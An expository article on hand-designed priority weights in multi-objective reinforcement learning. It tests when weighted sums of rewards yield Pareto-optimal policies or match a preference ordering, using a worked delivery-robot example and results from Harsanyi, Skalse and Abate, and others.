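# Hand-Designed Priority Weights in Multi-Objective Agents: When They Satisfy Preference and Optimality Conditions

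## What priority weights are and what can be asked of them

An automated agent often has more than one goal. For example, the truck-driving software in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) must trade safety against time and energy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the usual approach is to give each goal its own reward, multiply each reward by a number, called a priority weight, that represents the goal's importance, and add up the results. In many working systems, a person chooses the weights, watches what the agent does, and adjusts them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, criticizes developers for often combining objectives "ad hoc,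 with no clear justification".

How priority weights can be justified depends on what we require of them. We might require only that the agent behave so that no objective could be improved without worsening another, or we might require that its scores agree with someone's preferences over every possible way of behaving. Stating these requirements exactly takes some notation, which we introduce with a small example.

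### A robot with two objectives

A robot has to deliver a parcel from a depot to a customer's door, either across a crowded square or along a quiet lane around it. The *states* are the robot's possible locations: the depot, the near, middle and far parts of the square, five stretches of lane, and the door. The *actions* are what the robot can do in each state. In the depot, it can wait, enter the square or enter the lane. In the square, it can move forward slowly by one part or dash straight to the door. In the lane, it can only continue to the next stretch. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

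Each *objective* has its own reward function. The speed objective gives a reward of 10 on the step that brings the robot to the door. The safety objective gives −5 for a dash through the crowd, −0.5 for each creeping step, and 0 otherwise. Both are Markov rewards, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Together they make the robot's task a multi-objective Markov decision process, which differs from the ordinary single-objective kind only in that each step yields a list of rewards, one per objective, instead of a single number (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*).

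A *discount factor*, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The *return* of an objective is the expected total of its discounted rewards, written J1 for speed and J2 for safety. If the robot dashes, it enters the square on step 0 and reaches the door on step 1, so J1 = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and J2 = 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. If it creeps, it arrives on step 3 with J1 = 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, and its three creeping steps give J2 = −0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), about −1.22. If it takes the lane, it arrives on step 5 with J1 = 5.90 and J2 = 0.

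The *weighted sum*, or linear scalarization, turns each pair of returns into one score, w1 J1 + w2 J2. By convention the weights add up to 1.

| Policy | J1 (speed) | J2 (safety) | Score at w = (0.8, 0.2) | Score at w = (0.5, 0.5) | Score at w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 9.00 | −4.50 | **6.30** | 2.25 | −1.80 |
| Creep | 7.29 | −1.22 | 5.59 | **3.04** | 0.48 |
| Lane | 5.90 | 0.00 | 4.72 | 2.95 | **1.18** |

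Each of the three weightings has a different winner. The method is popular in large part because it is convenient. As Roijers and colleagues explain, when the objectives share a discount factor, a designer can apply the weights to the rewards at each step and pass the result to any standard single-objective algorithm.

A weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the score, so it has meaning only relative to that unit. If the designer had measured harm in units one tenth the size, equal weights would give −18 for dashing, −2.45 for creeping and 2.95 for the lane, and the robot would take the lane. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point. Some systems rescale each reward before weighting it, in which case the weight applies to the rescaled reward.

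### Who supplies the weights

The designer often chooses the weights. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to carry loose, stacked boxes over rough ground. Their baseline controller adds up twenty-one reward terms with fixed weights, which range in size from 0.00000025 on joint acceleration to 10 on violating a joint limit. The joint acceleration weight partly reflects the units and partly what made the robot walk, since nobody has a preference about joint acceleration that precise.

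In other systems the user supplies the weights, though rarely as numbers. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, observe that people find numerical weights hard to specify and interpret. Users of their navigation robot instead give instructions in plain language, such as to keep further away from people. One language model stores each instruction as a rule, and another turns the stored rules and a description of the scene into a weight vector.

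A tuning procedure can set the weights. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes the manual version, in which a developer who sees the agent hit its target too hard raises the collision penalty and retrains the agent. The automated version uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, and every setting it tries requires a training run of several thousand episodes. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) gives default reward weights for simulated tasks such as a lunar lander, and the ranges to search. Such a search needs a score to judge the weights it tries, and somebody has to choose that score, so whose preference it should reflect remains an open question.

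Roijers and colleagues distinguish cases in which the weights are known before learning starts from cases in which they become known only when someone must pick a policy. A mining company whose weights are the day's mineral prices is in the second situation, so it does better to prepare a policy in advance for each range of prices. In other cases, nobody ever states weights. A committee deciding whether a faster train line is worth a spoiled view may be unable to put a number on the view but still able to choose from a list of finished plans, because weighing hypothetical trade-offs is usually harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

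### Weights that change while the agent acts, and weights that change while it learns

The term "dynamic weights" refers to two different practices. A *priority schedule* changes the weights while the agent acts, so it is part of the agent's objective. A *training schedule* changes the weights during learning. It affects which policy the agent learns, but it need not describe anyone's preference.

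A priority schedule is easiest to justify when the importance of the objectives changes. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example that when fuel prices rise, a shorter journey may no longer be worth the extra fuel. Other schedules respond to the agent's condition. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built a three-by-three grid world where an agent gathers fruit for achievement and batteries for energy, and wrote two such schedules by hand. One puts weight 0.9 on energy when the charge is at 3 or below, and 0.9 on achievement otherwise. The other puts all the weight on energy while any battery remains, and all of it on achievement afterwards.

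Both rules sound sensible, but the agent survived an average of 11.81 steps under the charge rule and 14.53 under the battery rule. The best fixed weighting, an even split, reached 12.88, and a schedule that a neural network had learned specifically for survival reached 14.97. The charge rule was therefore worse than leaving the weights at an even split, which could not be predicted from the wording of the rules.

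Namura and colleagues also used a network to adjust the weights every 0.08 seconds during movement. On a route with a steep slope, the weight on keeping the boxes steady was about 0.95 at standstill, between 0.5 and 0.7 on the flat, and about 0.9 on the way down.

Weights can also be used to schedule training. *SAW* (2026), a study of language models trained on several rewards, observes that a model masters different objectives at different rates, so the reward for an easy objective eventually carries mostly noise. Shifting weight towards what the model has yet to learn then makes better use of training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to be accurate, concise and clear. One of their methods keeps the weights a person has set, such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and multiplies the whole reward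 by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that grows when the latest version of the model achieves a combination of results that no earlier version matched. Another shifts the weights themselves towards the objectives whose learning helps most overall.

The two practices can be told apart by checking whether any weights still change after training stops. In the work of Lu and colleagues none do, and the last weights in the training log do not show how much anyone values brevity. Namura and colleagues used both practices in one system. They first trained their controller on weights drawn at random for each episode, which represent nobody's wishes and serve only to make the controller usable at any setting. They then added a network that adjusts the weights on the slope, and this network still controls them when the robot walks.

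### Four conditions, from weak to strong

One can ask of a weighting that:

1. the policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal, so that no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another;
2. that policy is the one people actually want;
3. the weighted sum ranks all policies, good and bad, as their preference does;
4. this ranking also obeys the axioms of rational choice, at every moment of the run and not only at its start.

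Pareto optimality rules out any policy that could improve on one objective without doing worse on another. If the robot creeps for one step and then dashes, its returns are 8.10 for speed and −4.50 for safety. Dashing at once is exactly as safe and gets there sooner, so the hesitant policy is not Pareto optimal. Such a policy can never rank first if every weight is strictly positive, a result that *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls classical. A zero weight removes this guarantee. If speed has zero weight, for example, waiting in the depot forever scores as well as taking the lane.

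The guarantee applies to the process in which the score is defined, which can differ from the process used in practice. Namura and colleagues tested their controller at 21 evenly spaced weightings. Wherever the weight on the boxes was below 0.4, the robot often dropped them and did worse on both objectives than at other settings, although nearly all of those weightings were strictly positive. The robot could continue after a drop in training, but a drop ended the run in the test. Most likely, the weights were sound under the training conditions, but the team measured them under the test conditions.

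Dashing, creeping and taking the lane are all Pareto optimal among the policies considered so far, so the first condition does not choose between them. The second condition, that the agent follow the policy people want, does choose between them, but weights can fail to meet it. Roijers and colleagues imagine the owner of some mining equipment who can send it to either of two sites with one mineral each, or to a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it serves different clients. If each single-mineral site yields 10 kilos and the mixed site yields 4 kilos of each mineral, then for any weights that sum to 1, one of the single-mineral sites scores at least 5 and the mixed site scores 4. No weighting therefore selects the owner's choice if these three policies are the only ones available.

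Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any policy that fixes one action per state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. A designer who can write any reward can therefore make any such policy optimal, but a designer who sets weights has to work with the rewards already given.

### Why the runner-up matters

Skalse and Abate argue that it matters how a weighting ranks bad policies, because in complex environments the agent often cannot find the best one. No one expects to find the globally best way for a robot to walk, for example, so the reward has to order correctly the imperfect policies that the algorithm might actually produce.

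The delivery robot shows how a weighting can misrank the options without anyone noticing. Suppose its owner prefers creeping to the lane and the lane to dashing. Equal weights give the same ranking. If the weights shift slightly, to 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, creeping still wins with 3.89, but dashing comes second with 3.60 and the lane last with 3.54. As long as the robot learns to creep, it behaves the same under both weightings. If it never learns to move slowly in a crowd, it will take the lane under equal weights but cross the square at full speed under the shifted ones. People usually check a weighting by inspecting the best policy, which would not reveal this difference.

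Developers also rely on the ranking directly. Namura and colleagues trained each baseline for 130,000 iterations. Every candidate was imperfect, and for the real robot they chose the saved version with the highest summed return over successful trials.

Skalse and Abate use the full policy ordering as their standard because usually no one can list beforehand the policies that training might plausibly produce. If someone could, ranking only those policies correctly would be enough.

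### The axioms

A weighting that faithfully copies a preference also copies its faults, so the last condition concerns the preference itself. Pitis brings together its three parts: the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under uncertainty, a rule about combining objectives, and a rule about time.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to gambles, including running a policy in an uncertain world. Demski gives their standard names in an Alignment Forum entry.

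- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so the robot's owner can always compare creeping with the lane.
- Transitivity: an owner who likes creeping at least as much as the lane, and the lane at least as much as dashing, likes creeping at least as much as dashing.
- Continuity: if creeping beats the lane and the lane beats dashing, some gamble between creeping and dashing is exactly as good as the lane. At equal weights it is the gamble with about an 89% chance of creeping.
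- Independence: an owner who prefers creeping to the lane also prefers a coin toss between creeping and waiting to a coin toss between the lane and waiting.

These conditions are not all equally secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view about how some pairs of options compare, and most decision theorists require only that the person could fill these gaps without violating the other conditions. Continuity rules out strict priority. Someone who puts safety strictly first prefers the lane to waiting and waiting to dashing, but will not accept even the smallest chance of a dash in exchange for any chance of the lane, so no gamble between the lane and a dash is exactly as good as waiting.

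Under *Pareto indifference*, if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference. If a second lane on the other side of the square is equally long and equally quiet, both returns are the same, so the robot's combined score must be the same. An owner who still prefers the left-hand lane, perhaps because it is prettier, has an objective that nobody wrote down. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, this rule and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms together imply that the combined value is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights need not be positive, so the rule alone does not guarantee a Pareto optimal result. Pitis chose it over stronger versions because it leaves room to ignore or even oppose a malicious party's wishes.

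*Dynamic consistency* requires an agent's preference today about tomorrow's choice to match the preference it will hold tomorrow. The robot violates this if its priority schedule has equal weights in the depot but puts 0.8 on speed once it is in the square. In the depot, creeping scores best, so the robot enters the square planning to creep. The new weights then favour dashing, so it dashes. Under the depot weights, dashing is the worst of the three outcomes, and taking the lane would have been better. Pitis's example is a procrastinator who plans to play today and work from tomorrow on, then finds the same plan just as attractive the next morning.

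Dynamic consistency may not always be desirable. Pitis assumes it as an axiom but objects to letting it settle policy over long horizons, because whoever chose first then determines every later decision. This objection is weak for a robot crossing a square, since depot and square are seconds apart and the owner has not changed. Fixed weights on objectives that share one discount factor automatically satisfy dynamic consistency, Pareto indifference and the four axioms on gambles, but they do not guarantee that the resulting ranking matches the owner's.

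## Testing whether a preference can be written as fixed weights

A weighted sum fixes a rate of exchange between objectives. If the delivery robot's weights are 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, one unit of safety is worth two thirds of a unit of speed, however safe or dangerous the robot already is. Before choosing the weights, a designer can ask the owner two questions. Would a large enough gain in speed make up for a small enough loss of safety? If so, is the rate of exchange the same at every level of speed and safety? If the owner cares about both objectives and answers no to either question, no fixed weights will reproduce the owner's ranking of policies.

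A coin toss makes the second question easier to answer. A *mixture policy* picks one of several policies at random at the start and then follows it, so its returns are the averages of theirs. Suppose the owner likes two policies equally. Weights that fit this preference give both policies the same score, so they also give that score to an even mixture, which chooses between the two by coin toss. If the owner likes the mixture better or worse than the two policies, no weights fit.

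For example, suppose two policies have returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their even mixture has returns (0.5, 0.5). An owner who judges each policy by its lower return assigns the three policies values of 0, 0 and 0.5, and so prefers the mixture. With weights w1 and w2, the policies score w1, w2 and (w1 + w2)/2. The mixture's score is the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both. Equal weights produce a three-way tie, and with any other weights the mixture ranks strictly between the two original policies.

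The coin toss does not detect strict priority. An owner who puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties is never indifferent between two policies with different returns, so there are no two such policies to toss a coin between. The first question reveals strict priority, because no gain in speed makes up for even the smallest loss of safety.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 gives conditions under which a combined preference has to be a weighted sum. It concerns a finite set of outcomes and several individuals, who may be people or the separate objectives of one agent. It assumes that:

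- each individual's preferences over gambles on the outcomes obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that an expected value Vi represents them;
- the combined preference obeys the same axioms, with an expected value V;
- the combined preference satisfies Pareto indifference;
- all these preferences use the same probabilities.

An expected value is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. By Pareto indifference, any shift in the probabilities that leaves every Vi unchanged also leaves V unchanged. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the Vi plus a constant, so V = c + w1 V1 + w2 V2 + ... for some constant c and some weights.

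Pitis points out that the same weights then apply in every state and to every policy. The assumption about probabilities is easy to miss because the theorem doesn't state it. Pitis defends the assumption for cases in which one agent serves several people and can apply its own probabilities to each person's values. The theorem fails if the people keep their own differing beliefs, a case covered in a later section.

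The theorem also does not determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add axioms that do. The most important is anonymity, which requires that the result not depend on who holds which preference. Their rule rescales each individual's utility so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. When the options are dashing, creeping and taking the lane, the rule is equivalent to weights of about 0.59 on speed and 0.41 on safety, and it ranks creeping first.

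The outcome depends on which options are available. Adding the option of waiting in the depot forever, with returns (0, 0), makes the range of speeds much wider and changes the weights to one third and two thirds. The lane then wins, even though nobody would choose to wait. Peitler and Schlag consider this dependence a legitimate effect of context, and they offer a second version that rescales over every conceivable option instead of the available ones. Anonymity is the harder assumption for a designer to accept. It is natural when the individuals are people, but an owner may have good reason to count safety more than speed.

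### What a single reward can reproduce

Harsanyi's theorem starts from axioms about preferences. Skalse and Abate proved a related result about reward functions. It covers tasks with k Markov rewards that share a discount factor, and any rule that ranks all policies by their returns J1, ..., Jk. If some single Markov reward produces the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor, then a weighted sum of the k rewards produces it too. So if no weights fit, a more complicated Markov reward, such as one with added bonuses and penalties, will not fit either.

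The proof uses a policy's visit counts. The *visit count* of a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. When the robot dashes, it enters the square on step 0, for a count of 1, and dashes on step 1, for a count of 0.9. Every return is a sum of these counts, each multiplied by a fixed reward, so returns are linear in the counts.

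Suppose a single reward R, with return J, ranks all policies correctly. The ranking depends only on J1, ..., Jk, so two policies that agree on all of these must also have the same J. From a policy that gives every action some probability, one can shift the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Any such shift that leaves J1, ..., Jk unchanged must also leave J unchanged. J is therefore a weighted sum of J1, ..., Jk, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights can be negative or zero.

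Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as an analogue of Harsanyi's, but it does not follow from his. Harsanyi assumes finitely many outcomes and applies Pareto indifference to every gamble over them. An agent that runs forever can have uncountably many possible histories, and it can only bring about the gambles that some policy produces in its environment. Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general under these conditions. His theorem also gives someone who accepts its axioms a reason to use a weighted sum, whereas Skalse and Abate's only limits what a Markov reward can express.

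The theorem also gives a quick check for a preference written as a formula. Fixed weights can express the preference if the formula is an increasing function of a weighted sum. For example, e^(J1 + J2) ranks policies the same way as J1 + J2. Fixed weights can't express the product J1 × J2 if both returns are positive and can vary independently, because the value of one more unit of J1, measured in units of J2, then depends on the level of J2.

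### Four rules that fixed weights cannot reproduce

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common rules for combining objectives. Fixed weights reproduce each rule only in special cases, where the rule no longer serves most of its purpose.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When fixed weights reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first objective, with later ones only breaking ties | Leaving aside objectives on which all policies tie, every objective ranks the policies in the same order as the first or in exactly the reverse order |
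| Best worst case | By the lowest of the returns | One objective has the lowest return under every policy, or all objectives rank the policies alike |
| Number of targets met | By how many objectives reach their targets | For each target, either all policies meet it or none does |
| Maximise subject to a floor | By the first objective until it reaches the floor, and by the second after that | All policies meet the floor, no policy meets it, or both objectives rank the policies alike |

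The robot can illustrate all four if we add waiting (0, 0) to dashing (9, −4.5), creeping (7.29, −1.22) and the lane (5.90, 0).

Suppose the owner wants as much speed as possible, provided that the safety return does not fall below −2.5. The owner then ranks creeping first, followed by the lane, waiting, and dashing. The lane beats waiting only if w1 is positive. Waiting beats dashing only if 4.5 w2 exceeds 9 w1, so w2 must be more than twice w1. Creeping beats the lane only if 1.39 w1 exceeds 1.22 w2, so w2 must be less than about 1.14 times w1. No weights satisfy all three conditions, so fixed weights cannot represent this preference even over four policies.

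Suppose the owner instead counts how many targets a policy meets, say a speed return of at least 7 and a safety return of at least −2.5. Creeping meets both targets, and the other three policies meet one each. The lane and waiting tie only if w1 is 0, and waiting and dashing then tie only if w2 is also 0. But with both weights at 0, creeping ties with them too, even though it meets more targets. The general reason is that as one policy changes gradually into another, its returns and any weighted sum of them also change gradually, whereas the number of targets met stays constant and then jumps.

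Fixed weights cannot represent strict priority, but this is harder to detect because the failure appears only with mixtures. With safety first, the order is the lane, waiting, creeping, dashing, and weights of 0.1 on speed and 0.9 on safety reproduce it, with scores of 0.59, 0, −0.37 and −3.15. A robot that creeps with probability p and otherwise takes the lane carries some risk, so strict priority ranks it below waiting for any p above zero. Under these weights, however, an even mixture scores 0.11 and beats waiting. More weight on safety lowers the value of p below which the mixture beats waiting, but as long as speed has some weight, a small enough p still does. A large enough gap between the weights can nonetheless put the right policy first, as a later section explains.

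For this robot, weights of 0 on speed and 1 on safety reproduce the best-worst-case rule exactly. No policy has a negative speed return or a positive safety return, so the worst return is always the safety return. The rule therefore ignores speed, and the robot is indifferent between taking the lane and waiting forever. If the designer added 8 to every safety return, the rule would rank creeping first, with a worst return of 6.78, and waiting last, with 0. Adding a constant never changes the ranking from a weighted sum. Anyone who ranks by the worst return therefore has to justify each scale's zero point as well as its unit size.

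Skalse and Abate's corollary for this rule leaves out the case in which all objectives rank the policies the same way. Fixed weights also work in that case, because the returns all rise and fall together, and the lowest return moves with them.

### When only the best policy matters

Several of these failures concern policies that nobody wants, such as dashing or waiting forever. A designer who can find the best policy exactly and doesn't need to rank the others can accept a weaker standard, under which the problem almost disappears. As noted in the previous section, for any policy that fixes one action per state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other.

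This reward may still rank the other policies badly. Suppose the prescribed policy is to creep. A robot that takes the lane departs from the plan on step 0 and gets −1. A robot that dashes departs from it on step 1 and gets −0.9. The reward therefore ranks dashing above taking the lane only because the dash comes one step later. An agent that failed to learn creeping would be pushed towards the policy the owner likes least. The construction also assumes that the designer already knows the right action in every state, which would leave the agent little to learn.

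Some preferences fail even the weaker standard. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions for each state, and any policy that chooses only from these sets is optimal. If a Markov reward makes both "always go left" and "always go right" optimal, it therefore also makes switching between them optimal. For the same reason, a Markov reward cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

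A computer can run the test if the environment is small and the designer knows it completely. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether any Markov reward expresses a given task and construct one if it exists. If the objectives are fixed, the designer can run a narrower check, as was done by hand for the floor above. Each statement that one policy is better than another is a linear inequality in the weights, and a linear program can determine whether any weights satisfy all of them. If none do, no fixed weights on these objectives can express the preference. Weights that do satisfy them may still misorder policies that are not on the list, as the strict-priority example shows.

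### The dispute over a single reward

These results are part of a long-running argument about whether a single number is enough to define an agent's goals. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different proposal, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. In one of its examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and it may have to learn to navigate, use tools and persuade people to help to do this well.

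If this proposal is right, many different rewards would produce similar abilities, and it does not matter whether the reward matches anyone's preference. Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from Sutton's in a footnote. But they also write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse attitudes. They call multi-objective learning a special case and argue that solutions to special cases do not usually generalise.

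Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a list of rewards is the general case. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. They agree that a single reward can represent a weighted combination, but point out that the combination may not capture what the agent's users want, and that no single number can represent strict priority. They also argue that an agent that observes its rewards separately can learn about objectives that currently carry no weight, so it can adapt quickly when priorities change.

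Vamplew and colleagues base part of their case on biology. Animals respond to hunger, thirst and pain through separate systems, and pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is evidence about how animals evolved, but it does not rule out a single reward producing the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate's theorem is firmer support for what Vamplew and colleagues claim about expressing preferences, but it does not address their claim about intelligence.

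In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) look for the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference over gambles on histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. If the preference obeys the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and a reward equal to the change in utility at each step reproduces the preference. This reward may depend on the entire history.

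For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Adding the same step before two possible futures must multiply the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount factor, which may vary from step to step. They prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

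Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can express the standard risk-averse attitudes across all possible histories. In *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, the environment issues the reward and may respond to the agent's whole history. A reward that depends on that history can express these attitudes, so much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from different assumptions about what a reward may depend on.

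Even a reward with memory cannot reproduce some preferences. The owner who judges policies by the lower of their two expected returns likes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally but prefers a coin toss between them to either. No reward can reproduce this preference because it violates the independence axiom.

Bowling and colleagues show that floors on expected returns violate independence too. With the robot's floor at −2.5, the owner prefers the lane to dashing. If each option is mixed evenly with the lane, the first mixture is still the lane, with returns of (5.90, 0), and the second is half dash and half lane, with returns of about (7.45, −2.25). The second mixture meets the floor and is faster, so the owner's preference reverses even though both options were mixed with the same thing.

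The conflict between such preferences and the reward hypothesis could be the fault of either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must exclude goals that are incomparable or that have no common scale. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals can be expressed rationally, in the sense of the axioms. An owner who insists on a safety floor is not obviously irrational, so this assumption needs an argument in each case. Either way, the designer's weights will not reproduce what the owner wants.

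### What to do when the test fails

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has three time intervals left before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, one ride in each, or two in the second. Let w1 and w2 be the weights on rides in the first and second neighbourhoods. The balanced plan beats the first plan only if w2 is more than twice w1, and it beats the third only if w1 is greater than w2. No positive weights meet both conditions. When no weights fit, the designer can give the agent the nonlinear preference itself, but must first decide whether that preference applies to each run or to the average over many runs.

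A common alternative is *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the totals, which for two objectives is the square root of their product. It gives the balanced plan 1 and the other two 0. Maximising it requires memory, because the taxi must serve a ride in the first neighbourhood and then, back in the same state, leave instead of serving another.

Peng and colleagues explain why the usual methods fail. Suppose an agent can choose a future worth (1, 1) or one worth (10, 0), and judges them by the product of their entries. The first future is better, at 1 against 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second future is better, at 100 against 11.

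The solution is a form of *state augmentation*, which adds a summary of the past to what the agent observes. The agent tracks the reward accumulated on each objective and the number of steps left. The algorithm finds the best action for every combination of state, accumulated rewards and steps left. It works backwards from the last step, where the value is the welfare of the final totals. Since the totals can take too many values to list, the algorithm rounds them down to a grid.

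For smooth welfare functions and a fixed number of objectives, Peng and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the best achievable welfare and that computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Fixing the number of objectives matters because a grid with 100 levels per objective has 10,000 points for two objectives and 100 million for four. The smoothness requirement excludes counting targets, since a tiny change in a total can change the count.

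Their method maximises the expected welfare of a run. Other methods maximise the welfare of the expected returns, which can give very different results. If the taxi follows the first plan with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.6, its expected totals are (1.2, 1.2). These have a Nash welfare of 1.2, so the mix looks better than the balanced plan. But in every run one neighbourhood gets no rides, so the expected Nash welfare is 0. Using expected returns may be acceptable for a taxi that repeats the same shift daily and serves the same people, but it is a poor guide if each run affects different people or happens only once.

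*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) takes the approach based on averages. It uses the *generalized Gini welfare function*, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. Each weight is attached to a rank, so an objective's weight changes when its rank does. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the taxi's three plans score 0.9, 1 and 0.6, so the balanced plan scores highest.

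Siddique and colleagues prove that for concave welfare functions made up of linear pieces, such as the Gini function, each fair policy is also optimal for some fixed weights. The taxi example shows that this result depends on allowing policies to choose at random. If the taxi must commit to one of the three plans, the balanced plan scores highest under the Gini function, but no fixed weights select it. If the taxi may also choose at random between plans, the best option is the 0.4 and 0.6 mixture, with a score of 1.2. Fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 make this mixture optimal, but only in a tie with the two lopsided plans it combines. Maximising the weighted sum therefore doesn't single out the mixture, and the designer still needs the welfare function to choose among the tied policies.

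They also show that policies which remember past rewards, or which act at random, can be fairer than policies that do neither. In experiments in three domains, their methods found fairer solutions than existing multi-objective methods. Since they measure fairness by the welfare score itself, these results show that the methods optimise the chosen function well, but not that the people affected would regard the outcomes as fair.

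Skalse and Abate outline a more general method for preferences over expected returns. If a smooth function U(J1, ..., Jk) represents the preference, the agent can adjust its policy in the direction that increases U fastest. Each update is equivalent to one for a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is the rate at which U rises with that objective's return. These weights change as the policy improves, so they form a training schedule, but one derived from a stated preference.

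A rule with sharp corners needs a smooth approximation before it can be tested. For the best-worst-case rule, Skalse and Abate take a weighted average of the returns, weighting each return Ji in proportion to e^(−αJi) so that lower returns count for more. At α = 2, the policies worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score about 0.12, and their even mixture scores 0.5. No fixed weights could rank the mixture above both. As α approaches 0, the approximation becomes the plain average and the three policies tie again.

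A designer may still prefer fixed weights because they make training simpler. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose in the worst case when a single reward only approximates the real preference.

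## Choosing fixed weights that lead to a Pareto optimal policy

Pareto optimality is the weakest of the four conditions, and a designer can meet it even with weights that match nobody's full ranking of policies. Strictly positive weights are enough to guarantee it. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If a policy dominated the one with the highest weighted sum, positive weights would give the dominating policy an even higher sum, which is impossible.

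This argument holds in any environment and for any kind of policy, but it assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum. If training stops at a policy whose weighted sum is ε below the maximum, a dominating policy may exist, and it can improve objective i by at most ε/w_i. An imperfectly trained agent can therefore miss the largest improvements on the objectives with the smallest weights. With ε = 0.1, the missed improvement is at most 0.2 for an objective with weight 0.5, but can reach 10 for an objective with weight 0.01.

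If one weight is zero, the policy with the highest weighted sum is guaranteed only to be *weakly Pareto optimal*, which means that no available policy does better on every objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-step choice in which the two best actions return (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first objective, these actions tie, so the agent may lose 0.5 on the second objective without gaining anything on the first. A weight of 0.001 on the second objective breaks the tie, but only by 0.0005, which may be too small a difference for a learning algorithm to detect. If only one pair of returns reaches the maximum sum, the policy is Pareto optimal even with a zero weight, because a policy that dominated it would have to reach the same sum with a different pair of returns.

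Whether a policy is Pareto optimal can also depend on the starting state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. An agent that picks its actions by a fair coin gets returns of (8.25, 5.25) if it starts in the first state and (12.75, 3.75) if it starts in the second. Choosing the first action 60% of the time in the first state and always in the second changes these returns to (8.90, 5.60) and (16.30, 3.20). Both returns from the first state rise, so the coin-tossing policy is not Pareto optimal for an agent that always starts there. However, the second return from the second state falls, and no other change raises one of the four returns without lowering another. The coin-tossing policy is therefore Pareto optimal if one counts each objective in each starting state separately. A policy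 that maximises a positively weighted sum of the objectives from every state is Pareto optimal in both senses.

### Whether some weights reach every Pareto optimal policy

The owner of the mining equipment from the first section can send it to a site that yields (10, 0), one that yields (0, 10) or a mixed site that yields (4, 4). No site dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. But no weights select the mixed site, because it always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5.

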